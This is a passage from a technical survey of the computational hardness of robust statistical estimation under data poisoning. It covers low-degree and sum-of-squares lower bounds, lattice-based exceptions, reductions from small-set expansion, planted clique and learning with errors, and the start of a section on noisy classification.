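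For small ε, the exponent of d is about ε²/ρ² in this lower bound and about ε/ρ² for the sum-of-squares algorithm. The algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas closes most of this difference, with a sample size whose exponent is of order ε²/ρ². Like the higher-moment filter described earlier, it uses moments to narrow the brute-force search to a small subspace, in this case moments up to order (ε/ρ)². Its running time is polynomial in n and d but contains a factor at least doubly exponential in ε²/ρ², so the algorithm is practical only for modest accuracy.

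In linear regression the gap nearly disappears, even if the probability that a point is missing depends on both its input and its response. Minimising a simple convex function gives almost the best possible error in polynomial time. If the adversary can instead change responses, the best possible error is about the same, but the SQ bound described earlier rules out a similarly efficient SQ algorithm.

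### The low-degree conjecture

To conclude from these theorems that no fast algorithm exists, one must also assume that low-degree polynomials are as powerful as any fast algorithm for the problem. Samuel Hopkins proposed a precise version of this assumption in 2018 for data consisting of many bits that are independent under the first source. Under the second source, the distribution must stay the same if one relabels the underlying objects, as a planted clique's does when one renumbers the vertices. For n objects, he conjectured that if the advantage of degree-D polynomials tends to zero, no noise-tolerant algorithm can distinguish the sources in time n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

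Noise tolerance means that the algorithm still works after small random changes to the data. Without this condition, there are easy counterexamples. Gaussian elimination, for instance, can solve a large system of exact linear equations that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from a random one, but a few wrong equations make it fail.

Wein regards low-degree lower bounds as a reliable basis for conjectures about hardness, but he warns readers not to be overconfident. He argues that polynomials tend to capture the best known methods for this kind of problem. For planted clique, low-degree tests fail when the clique is much smaller than √N, and so does every known polynomial-time algorithm. A better algorithm would need a new idea, which may or may not exist. Wein limits the argument to "natural" problems with a highly symmetric input distribution, a class he does not formally define.

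Wein's framework also assumes that the analyst knows exactly how the data were generated, apart from random choices such as the hidden direction. A defender against poisoned data usually knows less, so a task that is hard for this analyst is also hard for the defender.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, by Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari, disproved Hopkins's version in 2025. Their counterexample uses noisy polynomial interpolation, in which some of the points lie on an unknown polynomial curve and the rest are random. Over a finite field, any k values of a random polynomial of degree k − 1 are independent and uniformly distributed, so a test that combines at most k values at a time cannot distinguish these values from noise. But fast list-decoding algorithms, developed for error-correcting codes, can find every low-degree curve that passes through enough of the points.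 They work even when most of the points are off the curve, so requiring noise tolerance does not exclude them.

The same paper gives a second example, with random matrices whose entries are not independent under the first source, so it falls outside Hopkins's conditions. Polynomials of degree up to a power of n have vanishing advantage, but the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two sources and tolerates noise. This algorithm is much more familiar than the one in the first example, and spectral methods like it are among the standard tools that low-degree polynomials were supposed to capture.

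*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (July 2026) reports that a version of the conjecture concerning only polynomial-time algorithms is also false.

The lower bounds remain valid because their proofs do not use the conjecture. But symmetry, independent noise and a vanishing advantage are no longer enough to infer that a problem is hard for every fast algorithm. That inference also needs evidence specific to the problem. For the hidden-direction problem, the evidence is fairly good when A is smooth, because no known algorithm beats the spectral method by more than a small factor. The interpolation counterexample also depends on algebraic structure that makes the data easier to recognise, which an adversary trying to hide poison has good reason to avoid.

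## Sum-of-squares lower bounds and the lattice exception

The lower bounds for statistical queries and polynomial tests do not in general cover convex programs, such as the sum-of-squares (SoS) estimators that exploit higher moments. In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a matching bound for SoS programs of slowly growing degree, which also need about d^((m+1)/2) samples to deal with a hidden direction when m moments are matched. Like the earlier bounds, this one does not apply to the lattice algorithms mentioned earlier, which work when the hidden distribution takes only a few exact values.

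### What it means for SoS to fail

An SoS algorithm searches for a proof, so a lower bound must show that some true statement has no proof of low degree. Here the statement is that n clean points, drawn from a standard Gaussian with n well above d, do not look like draws from A along any direction. Exhaustive search would confirm this.

To show that degree-D SoS cannot prove that no solution exists, even when this is true, one constructs a degree-D pseudoexpectation, the same stand-in for an average over solutions that SoS estimators compute. If there is such a pseudoexpectation, no degree-D SoS proof can rule out a solution.

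For example, three signs, each +1 or −1, cannot add up to 0, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd. At degree 2, however, a pseudoexpectation can give each sign the value 0, each square the value 1 and each product of two different signs the value −1/2. Every squared linear expression then gets a non-negative value, as the definition requires, and the square of the sum gets 3 + 6 × (−1/2) = 0. So no degree-2 proof shows that the sum is nonzero.

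Degree 4 is enough to show the contradiction. If S is the sum of the pairwise products of the three signs, then (1 + S)² = 4(1 + S) for any choice of signs. So 1 + S equals (1 + S)²/4 and cannot be negative, but the values above would make it −1/2.

For the hidden-direction problem, the unknowns are the d coordinates of v. Diakonikolas and colleagues restrict each coordinate to ±1/√d, which simplifies the calculations. A pseudoexpectation of degree D must meet three conditions:

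- It gives the constant 1 the value 1, and it treats each vᵢ² as equal to 1/d.
- For each Hermite polynomial of degree up to D, it gives the polynomial's average over the projected data v·x the same value as under A, to within about 1/√n.
- It gives every squared polynomial a non-negative value.

If such a pseudoexpectation exists for clean data, the SoS program cannot certify that the data have no hidden direction. It would report a possible hidden direction in both clean and poisoned data.

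### Pseudo-calibration

Guessing suitable values is difficult because they must depend on the data. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced a recipe for choosing them, called pseudo-calibration, in 2016 in their work on planted clique. It starts from the poisoned source, in which v really exists. For each product of coordinates, such as v₁v₂, the recipe picks a low-degree polynomial F of the data such that, for every low-degree polynomial t,

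average of t × F over Gaussian data = average of t × v₁v₂ over poisoned data.

Only one F satisfies this. It is roughly the best low-degree estimate of v₁v₂ assuming the data have a hidden direction. Pseudo-calibration applies this estimate to data without one.

In the earlier example with three matched moments, A has a fourth moment of 5.7 instead of 3. The general formula that Diakonikolas and colleagues derive then gives, as the leading term in the value of vᵢvⱼ for i ≠ j,

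2.7 × n/(2d³) × Wᵢⱼ,

where W is the weighted matrix that the spectral method computes. If v existed, W would be close to 2.7 × vvᵀ given enough data. On clean data it is pure noise.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to check. The values satisfy vᵢ² = 1/d exactly, and with high probability the Hermite averages are close enough to those of A. The hard part is showing that every square gets a non-negative value.

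### Checking positivity

At degree 2, the values of the products vᵢvⱼ form a d × d matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries are 1/d. On clean data, W has positive and negative eigenvalues of order d/√n, so the off-diagonal part contributes eigenvalues of order (n/d³) × (d/√n) = √n/d². This is smaller than 1/d as long as n is well below d². Beyond that, negative eigenvalues appear and the pseudoexpectation is no longer valid, so the construction fails at about the sample size where the spectral method begins to work.

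At higher degrees, the matrix has a row for each product of up to D coordinates, and its entries are complicated polynomials of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues write it as a sum of simpler matrices, each described by a small graph, and bound each one's eigenvalues from the shape of its graph. They then factor the whole matrix approximately as LQLᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues if Q has none.

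In earlier proofs of this kind, the largest part of Q was a constant matrix, so it was enough to show that the random terms were small. In the hidden-direction problem, a family of data-dependent terms is about as large as the constant one. The proof describes how these terms multiply and finds matrices with at most D + 1 rows that multiply in the same way. Positivity then follows from identities for products of Hermite polynomials.

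### The theorem and its reach

Suppose A matches the first m moments of a standard Gaussian, and m grows no faster than a power of log d. Then for any constant c between 0 and 1, with fewer than d^((1−c)(m+1)/2) samples and large enough d, the pseudoexpectation is valid with high probability up to any degree that grows more slowly than √(log d/log log d).

The theorem also requires that the Hermite averages of A not grow too fast with the degree, and that no low-degree polynomial have a much smaller mean square under A than under the Gaussian. The second condition excludes discrete distributions. For example, if A takes only the values +1 and −1, the polynomial x² − 1 has mean square zero under A.

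An SoS program of degree D takes about d^O(D) time, so by ruling out every fixed degree, the theorem rules out every polynomial-time program of this form. It also rules out programs that take slightly more than polynomial time, up to about d^√(log d), whereas exhaustive search takes 2^O(d). The degree it rules out grows very slowly with d. Ignoring constants, √(log d/log log d) is only about 2 when d is a million, and it doesn't reach 12, the degree of the SoS program described earlier for estimating a Gaussian's mean and covariance, until d is about 2^1500.

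The polynomials that define the pseudoexpectation can have a much higher degree than the SoS program, up to a small power of d, which is how the theorem includes the low-degree bound. Pseudo-calibration also produces a polynomial for the constant 1, and showing that this polynomial stays close to 1 amounts to showing that low-degree tests have little advantage. The theorem also includes an SQ bound, through the equivalence between low-degree tests and statistical queries. The SoS result therefore rules out more algorithms but is not independent evidence, because all three bounds depend on the same matched moments.

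The theorem also leaves out the extra variables that SoS estimators use to mark data points as clean, since its program has only the coordinates of v as variables. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect that adding them would help little, but their proof does not cover this case.

### Consequences for robust estimation

The table gives the consequences for contaminated data at a fixed corruption rate. It omits constants and the small loss c in the exponents. When most of the data are corrupt, α is the fraction that is clean.

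| Task | Adversary | Error the adversary can hide | Samples for any algorithm | Samples for SoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, variance at most 1 | Adds only | √ε | d | d² |
| Gaussian mean, variance exactly 1 | Adds and deletes | ε√log(1/ε)/m² | d | d^((m+1)/2) |
| Mean, m bounded moments | Adds only | ε^(1−1/m)/m | d | d^((m+1)/2) |
| Gaussian covariance, spectral norm | Adds only | A constant factor | d | d² |
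| Gaussian covariance, spectral norm | Adds and deletes | ε log(1/ε)/m⁴ | d | d^((m+1)/2) |
| List of candidate Gaussian means | Adds only | α^(−1/m) | d | d^((m+1)/2) |

In the first row, the data are Gaussian but the analyst knows only an upper bound on the variance. The published construction hides a shift of about √ε/100, which exceeds ε only when ε is below 1/10,000. Other choices of poison can hide larger shifts. For example, when ε = 1% and the clean variance along v is 2/3, two Gaussian clusters of poison can match three moments while hiding a shift of 0.05, five times ε.

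The sample size of SoS estimators that use p-th moments grows as d^O(p). The lower bound in the third row shows that some such growth is unavoidable for the SoS programs it covers. For eight bounded moments, it requires about d^4.5 samples, while the weaker bound for polynomial threshold tests requires d².

The last row covers list-decodable estimation, in which clean data are a minority. If only 10% of the data are clean, the adversary can add nine clusters that look exactly like the clean one but have different means, so an algorithm has to return a list of candidates. A few trusted data points could then identify the right one.

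With unlimited computation, a list of about 1/α candidates can come within order log(1/α) of the true mean. Fast algorithms seem to do worse because the adversary can surround a small clean cluster with data that make the whole distribution look Gaussian. If one point in a thousand is clean, an adversary who matches two moments can keep the true mean about 32 away from every candidate, ignoring constants. Matching three moments reduces this distance to 10 but raises the number of samples an SoS program needs from d^1.5 to d².

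### How lattice reduction finds a discrete direction

Suppose the hidden distribution takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. Its first three moments match a standard Gaussian's (0, 1 and 0), but its fourth is 1 instead of 3. The spectral method needs about d² samples, and low-degree polynomials fail with fewer. The 2024 theorem doesn't cover discrete distributions, but a 2020 proof shows that SoS programs fail on this problem with fewer than about d^(3/2) samples, even at degrees up to a small power of d.

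Yet d + 1 samples are enough for a polynomial-time algorithm to find v exactly, up to its sign, as Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) showed in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*. In 1,000 dimensions, this means 1,001 samples instead of about a million. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take d + 1 data points z₁, …, z_(d+1). Since there are more points than dimensions, some combination λ₁z₁ + … + λ_(d+1)z_(d+1) equals zero. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights λᵢ.
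2. Take the component of this equation along v. The component of each zᵢ is a sign sᵢ, so λ₁s₁ + … + λ_(d+1)s_(d+1) = 0. The weights are known and v no longer appears, so the signs are the only unknowns.
3. Find the signs that satisfy this equation.
4. Solve the linear equations v·zᵢ = sᵢ to get v.

In a two-dimensional example, the data points are z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), z₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and z₃ = (1.16, 0.38). They satisfy z₁ − 2.4z₂ − 3.4z₃ = 0, so the signs sᵢ = v·zᵢ must satisfy s₁ − 2.4s₂ − 3.4s₃ = 0. If s₁ = +1, the four choices of the other two signs make the left side −4.8, 2, 6.8 and 0, with the zero at s₂ = −1 and s₃ = +1. Solving v·z₁ = 1 and v·z₂ = −1 then gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

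Trying every choice of signs would take about 2^d steps in d dimensions. Lattice reduction avoids this by turning step 3 into a search for a short vector. For any integers t₁, …, t_(d+1), form the vector

(K(λ₁t₁ + … + λ_(d+1)t_(d+1)), t₁, …, t_(d+1)),

where K is an enormous number. These vectors make up a lattice, a regular grid of points in space. The correct signs make the first entry zero, so their vector has a length of only √(d+1). Almost any other choice of small integers leaves a nonzero sum, which K magnifies.

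Finding the shortest vector in a lattice is hard in general. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm of 1982 quickly finds a vector that is at most about 2^(d/2) times longer than the shortest. This guarantee is usually poor, but it is good enough here because Zadik and colleagues prove that, with probability exponentially close to 1, every lattice vector that isn't a multiple of the correct one is longer than 2^(2d). LLL therefore returns the signs or a multiple of them.

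No algorithm can succeed with many fewer samples. With d − 1 points, even an analyst who knew all the signs would have only d − 1 linear equations for the d coordinates of v. Requiring v to have length 1 still generally leaves two candidates, and the analyst could do no better than choosing between them at random.

The method also works for other evenly spaced values, no matter how many moments match. The concurrent paper *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* extends it to distributions on any small set of known values. Statistical query algorithms don't benefit from exact values either, so the lower bounds for all three classes of algorithms do not apply to lattice reduction.

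### Why slight noise breaks it

The algorithm depends on the correct signs giving a sum of exactly zero. With d = 100, there are 2^101 ways to choose the signs. If the weights are of order 1, the sums are mostly between −20 and 20, and there are so many that some wrong choices come within about 10⁻²⁹ of zero by chance. If the values along v are off from ±1 by about 10⁻²⁰, the correct signs give a sum of about 10⁻¹⁹, and billions of wrong choices come just as close to zero.

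Recovery is even harder with LLL, because it may return any vector whose entries are at most exponentially large in d. There are about 2^(d²) of these, so with d + 1 samples the noise must be below about 2^(−d²), ignoring constants in the exponent. The second lattice paper improves this by using 2d samples, which give d separate equations. A wrong vector is much less likely to nearly satisfy all of them, so the method tolerates noise of about 2^(−d). It cannot tolerate much more, because LLL's approximation factor is exponential.

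Even storing the data can add too much noise, because ordinary 64-bit numbers have a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, far above 2^(−d) once d is in the hundreds. The proof by Zadik and colleagues rounds each weight to about d⁴(log d)² binary digits, or more than two billion digits when d = 100.

If each of the two values is widened into a narrow Gaussian bump, the SoS theorem applies again. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that SoS then needs about d² samples for any fixed width, however small. It is still open whether another fast algorithm could succeed with about d samples when the bumps are narrow. The evidence of hardness is stronger for a finely spaced grid of values. When the noise shrinks only as a power of 1/d, that problem is as hard as lattice problems used in cryptography, through a version of learning with errors.

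Poisoned Gaussian data rarely have the exact structure that lattice reduction needs. Even if the adversary places all the poison on a few exact values, the clean data still spread smoothly along v. The method in the second lattice paper requires all but about a 1/d share of the data to lie near the known values, but poison makes up only an ε share. Lattice reduction could become relevant if the clean data barely varied along v, though the adversary could still defeat it by adding a little noise to the poison.

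### What the exceptions imply

The lattice result does not contradict the low-degree conjecture, which concerns problems that stay solvable after noise is added. But it shows that the noise has to affect the data along the direction v. In the example with two values, the data are exact along v and random in the other d − 1 directions. The noise in Hopkins's conjecture would mix every data point with an independent Gaussian point, which would also blur the values along v.

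Some exceptions tolerate noise. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) describes one that involves no algebraic structure, in which the task is to distinguish two sources of data. In the first, each point comes from a Gaussian whose overall scale is random, so the points vary widely in length. In the second, a small share α of the points lie on a single unknown line through the origin, and the rest are distributed so that roughly the first √(log d/log log d) moments of the two sources match exactly.

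A test can tell the two apart by checking whether any two points lie almost on the same line through the origin. If α is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 contains about five points on the line, and checking all 12.5 million pairs is quick. In 1,000 dimensions, two unrelated points are nearly perpendicular, so a pair on the same line is easy to detect. The test still works if an adversary moves every point by a small constant fraction of its length.

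In a variant of the problem, an α fraction of the points lies at the origin. Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that the low-degree advantage stays bounded for degrees up to a power of d, even though checking for points near zero is enough to solve the problem. They argue that low-degree polynomials are good at detecting unusually large values but not unusually dense clusters. They conjecture that the version with a line is also hard for polynomial-time SQ algorithms, and suggest that it may be difficult for SoS.

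A lower bound for these classes is therefore more convincing if the contamination does not take exact values or form dense clusters. The smooth hidden-direction distributions used in robust estimation meet both requirements, because they have a density along v and any two points drawn from them are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

Planted clique is a less clear case because, as Zadik and colleagues point out, it isn't noise-tolerant in Hopkins's sense. Randomly redrawing a small fraction of the edges would destroy the clique. The low-degree conjecture would therefore support only the hardness of a noisier problem, finding a group of vertices with unusually many edges between them. Zadik and colleagues know of no reason to think lattice methods could find planted cliques, but they are somewhat more confident that the noisier problem is hard.

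## Reductions from problems believed to be hard

Reductions can give evidence against every polynomial-time algorithm, not just those in a restricted class. To show that robust estimation is hard, a reduction quickly turns each instance of a problem believed to be hard into a contaminated dataset. An accurate estimate from that dataset must reveal the answer to the original problem.

Reductions matter most for mean estimation with bounded fourth moments, because SQ lower bounds cannot show a superpolynomial gap there. Hopkins and Li reduce from a problem about graphs.

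### Small-set expansion

In a graph where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, the expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random neighbour of a random vertex in the set lies outside the set. A close-knit group in a social network has low expansion. A random 1% of the vertices has an expansion of about 0.99, because about 99% of each member's neighbours lie outside the set.

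In 2010, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the small-set expansion hypothesis. It holds that for every constant κ > 0 there is an ε for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of graph:

- Every set containing an ε share of the vertices has an expansion of at least 1 − κ. Such a graph is a small-set expander.
- Some set of that size has an expansion of at most κ.

The hypothesis is closely related to the better-known unique games conjecture and is less widely accepted than P ≠ NP. It concerns worst-case graphs, unlike the planted clique conjecture.

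### Turning a graph into a dataset

The reduction turns each vertex into a data point, using the matrix of probabilities for one step of a random walk on the graph. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every vertex, and the average over a vertex's neighbours equals the vertex's own number times the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is large, neighbours tend to have similar numbers. The reduction takes all d eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least 1/2. Each vertex's data point is the list of its d numbers, multiplied by the square root of the number of vertices. The average of xxᵀ over these data points x is exactly the identity matrix, so the covariance matrix gives almost no information about the graph.

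Suppose the graph consists of 100 groups of equal size, with edges only inside groups. Each group has expansion 0, and all its vertices map to the same point, at distance 10 from the origin and perpendicular to the points of the other groups. Along the direction of any one group's point, 1% of the data lie at 10 and the rest at 0, so the average fourth power is 100.

Now suppose that the vertices are all possible lists of d signs, and that each step of the walk flips every sign independently with probability 20%. In this graph, any set containing at most one in 10⁸ of the vertices has expansion at least 0.99. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and only 1 and 0.6 exceed the cut-off of 1/2. Each vertex therefore becomes its own list of signs, plus one coordinate that is the same for all vertices. As shown earlier, the fourth moment of such data is at most 3 in every direction.

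Hopkins and Li prove that the same contrast holds in general. If a set contains a fraction τ of the vertices and has expansion Φ, the average of its points has squared distance at least (1/2 − Φ)/τ from the origin. For a set with 1% of the vertices and expansion 0.05, the distance is at least 6.7. In a small-set expander, the average of the points in any set of that size is much closer to the origin.

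The proof of the second claim uses a random walk that starts from the small set. The large eigenvalues are at least 1/2, so the part of the walk's distribution that the data points record shrinks by at most half with each step. In a small-set expander, the whole distribution spreads out much faster, so the recorded part must have been small from the start. Otherwise, the walk would lead to a small set with low expansion.

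### Why certification is hard

An algorithm that could reliably detect large fourth moments would therefore solve the small-set expansion problem. Boaz Barak and colleagues had proved a version of this in 2012, but they left open whether the task becomes easy if many higher moments are also guaranteed to be small whenever the fourth moment is.

Hopkins and Li show that this extra knowledge doesn't help. They replace the dataset with a new one in which each point is the sum of k randomly chosen old points, divided by √k. If the old data have mean 0 and variance 1, this changes a fourth moment of M to 3 + (M − 3)/k. With k = 10,000, a fourth moment of 1,000,000 for a graph with a low-expansion set would become about 103, and a fourth moment of 1,000 for a small-set expander would become about 3.1. The summing also brings the higher moments of the expander's dataset close to Gaussian values.

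For any fixed number of moments, say 100, it is therefore hard to tell whether all 100 are bounded as they would be for a Gaussian, up to a constant, or whether the fourth moment in some direction exceeds any constant chosen in advance. However, if the old dataset has n points, a new one containing every combination of k of them has n^k. This is polynomial for fixed k, but n^10,000 is far beyond the size of any real dataset.

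The second result concerns resilience, which Jacob Steinhardt, Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant introduced. A dataset is (σ, ε)-resilient if deleting any ε fraction of its points moves the average by at most σ. Stability, the property behind the spectral filter, requires resilience and also limits how much the variance changes.

An exhaustive search can estimate the mean assuming only that the clean data are resilient. It looks for any resilient subset that contains a 1 − ε fraction of the data and returns the subset's mean. This subset shares most of its points with the clean data. Since both sets are resilient, their means are close to the mean of the shared points, so the error is of order σ.

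Resilience is hard to check efficiently if the small-set expansion hypothesis holds. The hypothesis implies that for every small constant s there is an ε for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish data that are (s√ε, ε)-resilient from data in which deleting some ε fraction moves the average by more than 0.4√ε. In the example with 100 groups, deleting one group moves the average by about 0.1, which is √ε. The proof gives an s of order κ^(1/8), so s = 0.1 requires κ to be around 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants. The hypothesis doesn't specify the matching ε, so the result doesn't show whether checking resilience is hard at a particular corruption rate such as 1%.

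These theorems limit current methods, which either certify moment bounds or check resilience. Extending either approach to achieve error well below √ε on general data would refute the hypothesis, but an estimator that achieved this error without certifying anything would not.

### Why estimation needs a stronger assumption

To show that no method can beat √ε, Hopkins and Li use the estimator to solve the graph problem. They run it on the data points from the graph and compare its output with the average of all the points. If the graph is a small-set expander, the data are resilient and the two should be close. If the graph has a low-expansion set, the points from that set can serve as the corruption, and an accurate estimator should then return the average of the other points, which is of order √ε away from the average of all the points.

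However, the estimator's guarantee applies only if the remaining points are resilient. In the example with 100 groups, they are not, because after one group is removed, deleting any of the other 99 would still move the average by about √ε. The estimator might then return anything, including the plain average.

Hopkins and Li therefore assume that the problem stays NP-hard when the graph either is a small-set expander or has one low-expansion set and every disjoint set of the same size has high expansion. They call this the unique small-set expansion hypothesis. Under it, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the mean of every resilient distribution with an error below a certain constant times √ε, unless P = NP. This holds even if the adversary can only add points and the clean data are so resilient that exhaustive search would have a much smaller error.

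The assumption is nonstandard. Hopkins and Li knew of no earlier use of it and no technique that could refute it. It may be equivalent to the ordinary hypothesis, but they leave this open.

Their theorem also covers only resilience. A version for bounded moments would have to control random walks of about log n steps on a graph with n vertices, and a walk that long might enter the one set with low expansion. The University of Washington notes list the bounded-moment case as an open problem. There is evidence that current methods cannot do better, but there is no proof under any standard assumption that every fast method must fail.

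Barak and colleagues also proved that approximating the largest fourth moment is hard under a different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (roughly, that some standard logic problems take exponential time to solve). Hopkins and Li could not adapt that proof, because they saw no way to turn its hard instances into data with many well-behaved moments.

### Sub-Gaussian data are an exception

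After Hopkins and Li's result, many researchers expected some sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, to have moment bounds without a short sum-of-squares proof. As mentioned earlier, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2024 that there are none. They proved that for some universal constant C, every sub-Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and every even p,

(Cp)^(p/2) ‖v‖^p − (p-th moment in direction v)

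is a sum of squares.

The proof shows that the sums of squares exist without constructing them:

1. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when no pseudoexpectation gives it a negative value. It is therefore enough to bound the largest value that any pseudoexpectation can give to the p-th moment of a large sample.
2. A theorem of Michel Talagrand compares sub-Gaussian and Gaussian data. For any fixed set of linear functions, the expected maximum over sub-Gaussian data is at most a constant times the expected maximum over Gaussian data.
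3. The p-th moment is not linear in the data, so Talagrand's theorem does not apply directly. Diakonikolas and colleagues introduce extra variables that turn it into a power of a linear expression.
4. They can then replace the data with Gaussian data, for which the bound was already known.

The theorem is consistent with the reduction because it concerns sub-Gaussian distributions, which have bounds on all their moments. The reduction controls moments only up to an order fixed in advance, and higher moments can be large. The theorem needs bounds only on moments up to order about d times a power of log d. Little is known about the cases between a constant number of bounded moments and that many. For instance, if the number of bounded moments is a power of log d, nobody knows whether the fourth moment always has a certificate.

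For robust estimation, the theorem implies that the sum-of-squares programs described earlier achieve an error of about ε^(1−1/t) on all sub-Gaussian data, for any fixed t, with d^O(t) samples. The best previous polynomial-time algorithms achieved only √ε, while exhaustive search achieves an error of order ε√log(1/ε). For distributions with somewhat heavier tails, which fall like e^(−|x|), it is still unknown whether even the fourth moment has a certificate.

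The same work gives an example where estimation appears to be easier than certification. Certificates of resilience for sub-Gaussian data are as good as those for Gaussian data, up to a constant factor. A fast algorithm that certified resilience of Gaussian data with σ close to ε would therefore make it possible to estimate every sub-Gaussian mean almost to within ε. The lower bounds from the previous sections suggest that this takes more than polynomially many samples. Yet the spectral filter quickly estimates a Gaussian's mean to within order ε√log(1/ε), because its guarantee requires the clean data to be stable but doesn't require a certificate that they are. So hardness of certification is weak evidence that estimation is hard, at least when the defender knows a lot about the clean data.

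### Planted clique with a leaked secret

Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, derive the gap between k log d and k² samples for robustly estimating a Gaussian mean with only k nonzero coordinates. Their derivation assumes a variant of the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs.

A reduction between random problems must preserve the hidden structure and also produce the right distribution. A reduction from planted clique to a Gaussian problem, for example, must turn a graph's random edges into Gaussian samples without weakening the clique's signal, which algorithms rely on.

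Brennan and Bresler describe a natural reduction that fails. It converts a graph with a planted clique into samples with a sparse mean, then corrupts an ε fraction of them at random. The result is a valid instance of the robust problem, but the reduction does not prove a gap. Whoever runs it knows which samples were corrupted and could give the estimator that information, which would leave the clean problem, where there is no gap. The choice of corrupted samples must therefore depend on the clique, whose position is unknown to whoever runs the reduction.

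They do this by revealing a little about where the clique is. In one version, the N vertices are divided into k known groups of equal size, and the clique has exactly one vertex in each group. The reduction can then turn each group into a block of samples, where the unknown position of the clique's vertex determines which samples are corrupt.

The leak is small. Specifying a clique of size 100 among a million vertices takes about 1,470 bits without the groups and 1,330 with them, so about 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates remain even when the groups are known. With or without the groups, two randomly chosen cliques share 0.01 vertices on average. Brennan and Bresler conjecture that a leak does not make the problem easy as long as large overlaps between two randomly chosen cliques are sufficiently rare, a condition that comes from the analysis of low-degree polynomials. The conjectured threshold for the version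 with groups is still a clique size of about √N.

A fast algorithm for robust sparse estimation that needed far fewer than k² samples would refute such a conjecture. The reduction is stronger evidence of hardness than the SQ bound because it does not depend on the kind of algorithm. But nobody has shown that the ordinary planted clique conjecture implies the versions with a leak. Exhaustive search solves planted clique in time N^O(log N), so a reduction from planted clique cannot rule out algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial. Brennan and Bresler's reductions also work from problems with a planted dense subgraph instead of a clique, and some of these may have no algorithm that runs in N^O(log N) time.

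### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is a problem used in cryptography that provably remains hard even when some information about its secret leaks. The task is to solve linear equations in modular arithmetic when each equation is slightly wrong. The secret s is a list of whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample consists of a random list a and the remainder when a·s + e is divided by q, where e is a small random error.

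For example, let q = 97 and s = (3, 10). If a = (20, 45), then a·s = 510, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 97. With an error of 1, the value in the sample is 26. Gaussian elimination fails because it adds multiples of many equations, and the combined errors soon become too large to recover s. Oded Regev showed in 2005 that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain worst-case lattice problems, and many encryption schemes now rely on the hardness of LWE.

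LWE leads to a hidden-direction problem in three steps:

1. Divide the equations by q, so that each sample gives the approximate fractional part of a·s/q.
2. Convert the random lists into Gaussian points x. Each sample now gives the approximate fractional part of v·x divided by a fixed spacing, where v is the secret direction.
3. Keep only the points for which this fractional part is close to 0. Along v, they lie near multiples of the spacing.

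The remaining points form thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to v, called parallel pancakes. With a spacing of 0.5, 17 layers contain more than 99.99% of the data. The data are almost exactly a mixture of Gaussians, each flattened along v. If the remainders in the original samples were random numbers unrelated to any secret, the same procedure would give an ordinary Gaussian. Anyone who could learn such mixtures quickly could therefore detect the secret in LWE. Papers from 2021 and 2022 gave such reductions, first from lattice problems and then directly from LWE.

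In their paper on sum-of-squares lower bounds, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that these reductions are tailored to this one hidden distribution and that none is known for other hidden distributions. The layers in this distribution come from the modular arithmetic in LWE. The distributions that hide corruption have no such repeating pattern and usually consist of one broad, clean Gaussian and a small amount of contamination.

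The number of samples is another obstacle. LWE is believed to stay hard with any polynomial number of samples, whereas the spectral method needs only about d^((m+1)/2) samples when m moments match. A reduction that explained the gap between d and d² samples for covariance estimation would have to produce fewer than about d² samples from its source problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that LWE may not be the right problem to reduce from.

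The table lists what each assumption implies for polynomial-time algorithms.

| Assumption | Problem | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small-set expansion | Certifying moment bounds from a fixed number of bounded moments | Impossible in general, even for the fourth moment |
| Small-set expansion | Certifying resilience | Impossible in general well below √ε |
| Unique small-set expansion (nonstandard) | Estimating the mean of resilient data | Error of order √ε is unavoidable |
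| None known | Estimating a mean with bounded fourth moments | Open, though current methods cannot beat √ε if small-set expansion is hard |
| Planted clique with a leaked secret | Estimating a k-sparse Gaussian mean from corrupted data | About k² samples are necessary |
| Learning with errors | Learning mixtures of many thin, parallel Gaussians | Impossible in general |
| None known | Estimating a Gaussian's covariance from corrupted data | Open, with lower bounds only for restricted classes of algorithms |

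## Learning classifiers from corrupted examples

The lower bounds so far concern numerical estimates such as a mean or a covariance. A classifier is a rule that assigns labels, such as marking emails as spam, and an attacker can corrupt both the emails and their labels in the training set. Classification also has information–computation gaps, and some of the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for estimation because it rules out every polynomial-time algorithm under cryptographic assumptions.

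### Malicious and nasty noise

In the standard model of classification, each training example consists of an input x and a label c(x), which is 0 or 1. The rule c is unknown but belongs to a known class, such as all small decision trees. The learner returns a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, clean input.

In Leslie Valiant's malicious noise model (1985), an adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability η and can replace it with any input and label. In the nasty noise model of Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz (2002), the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which η fraction to replace. A nasty adversary can therefore delete the examples that matter most, whereas a malicious adversary can in effect only add examples.

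Suppose that η is 5% and 3% of the training emails come from one bank. A malicious adversary can replace only about one in twenty of the bank's emails, while a nasty adversary can replace all of them.

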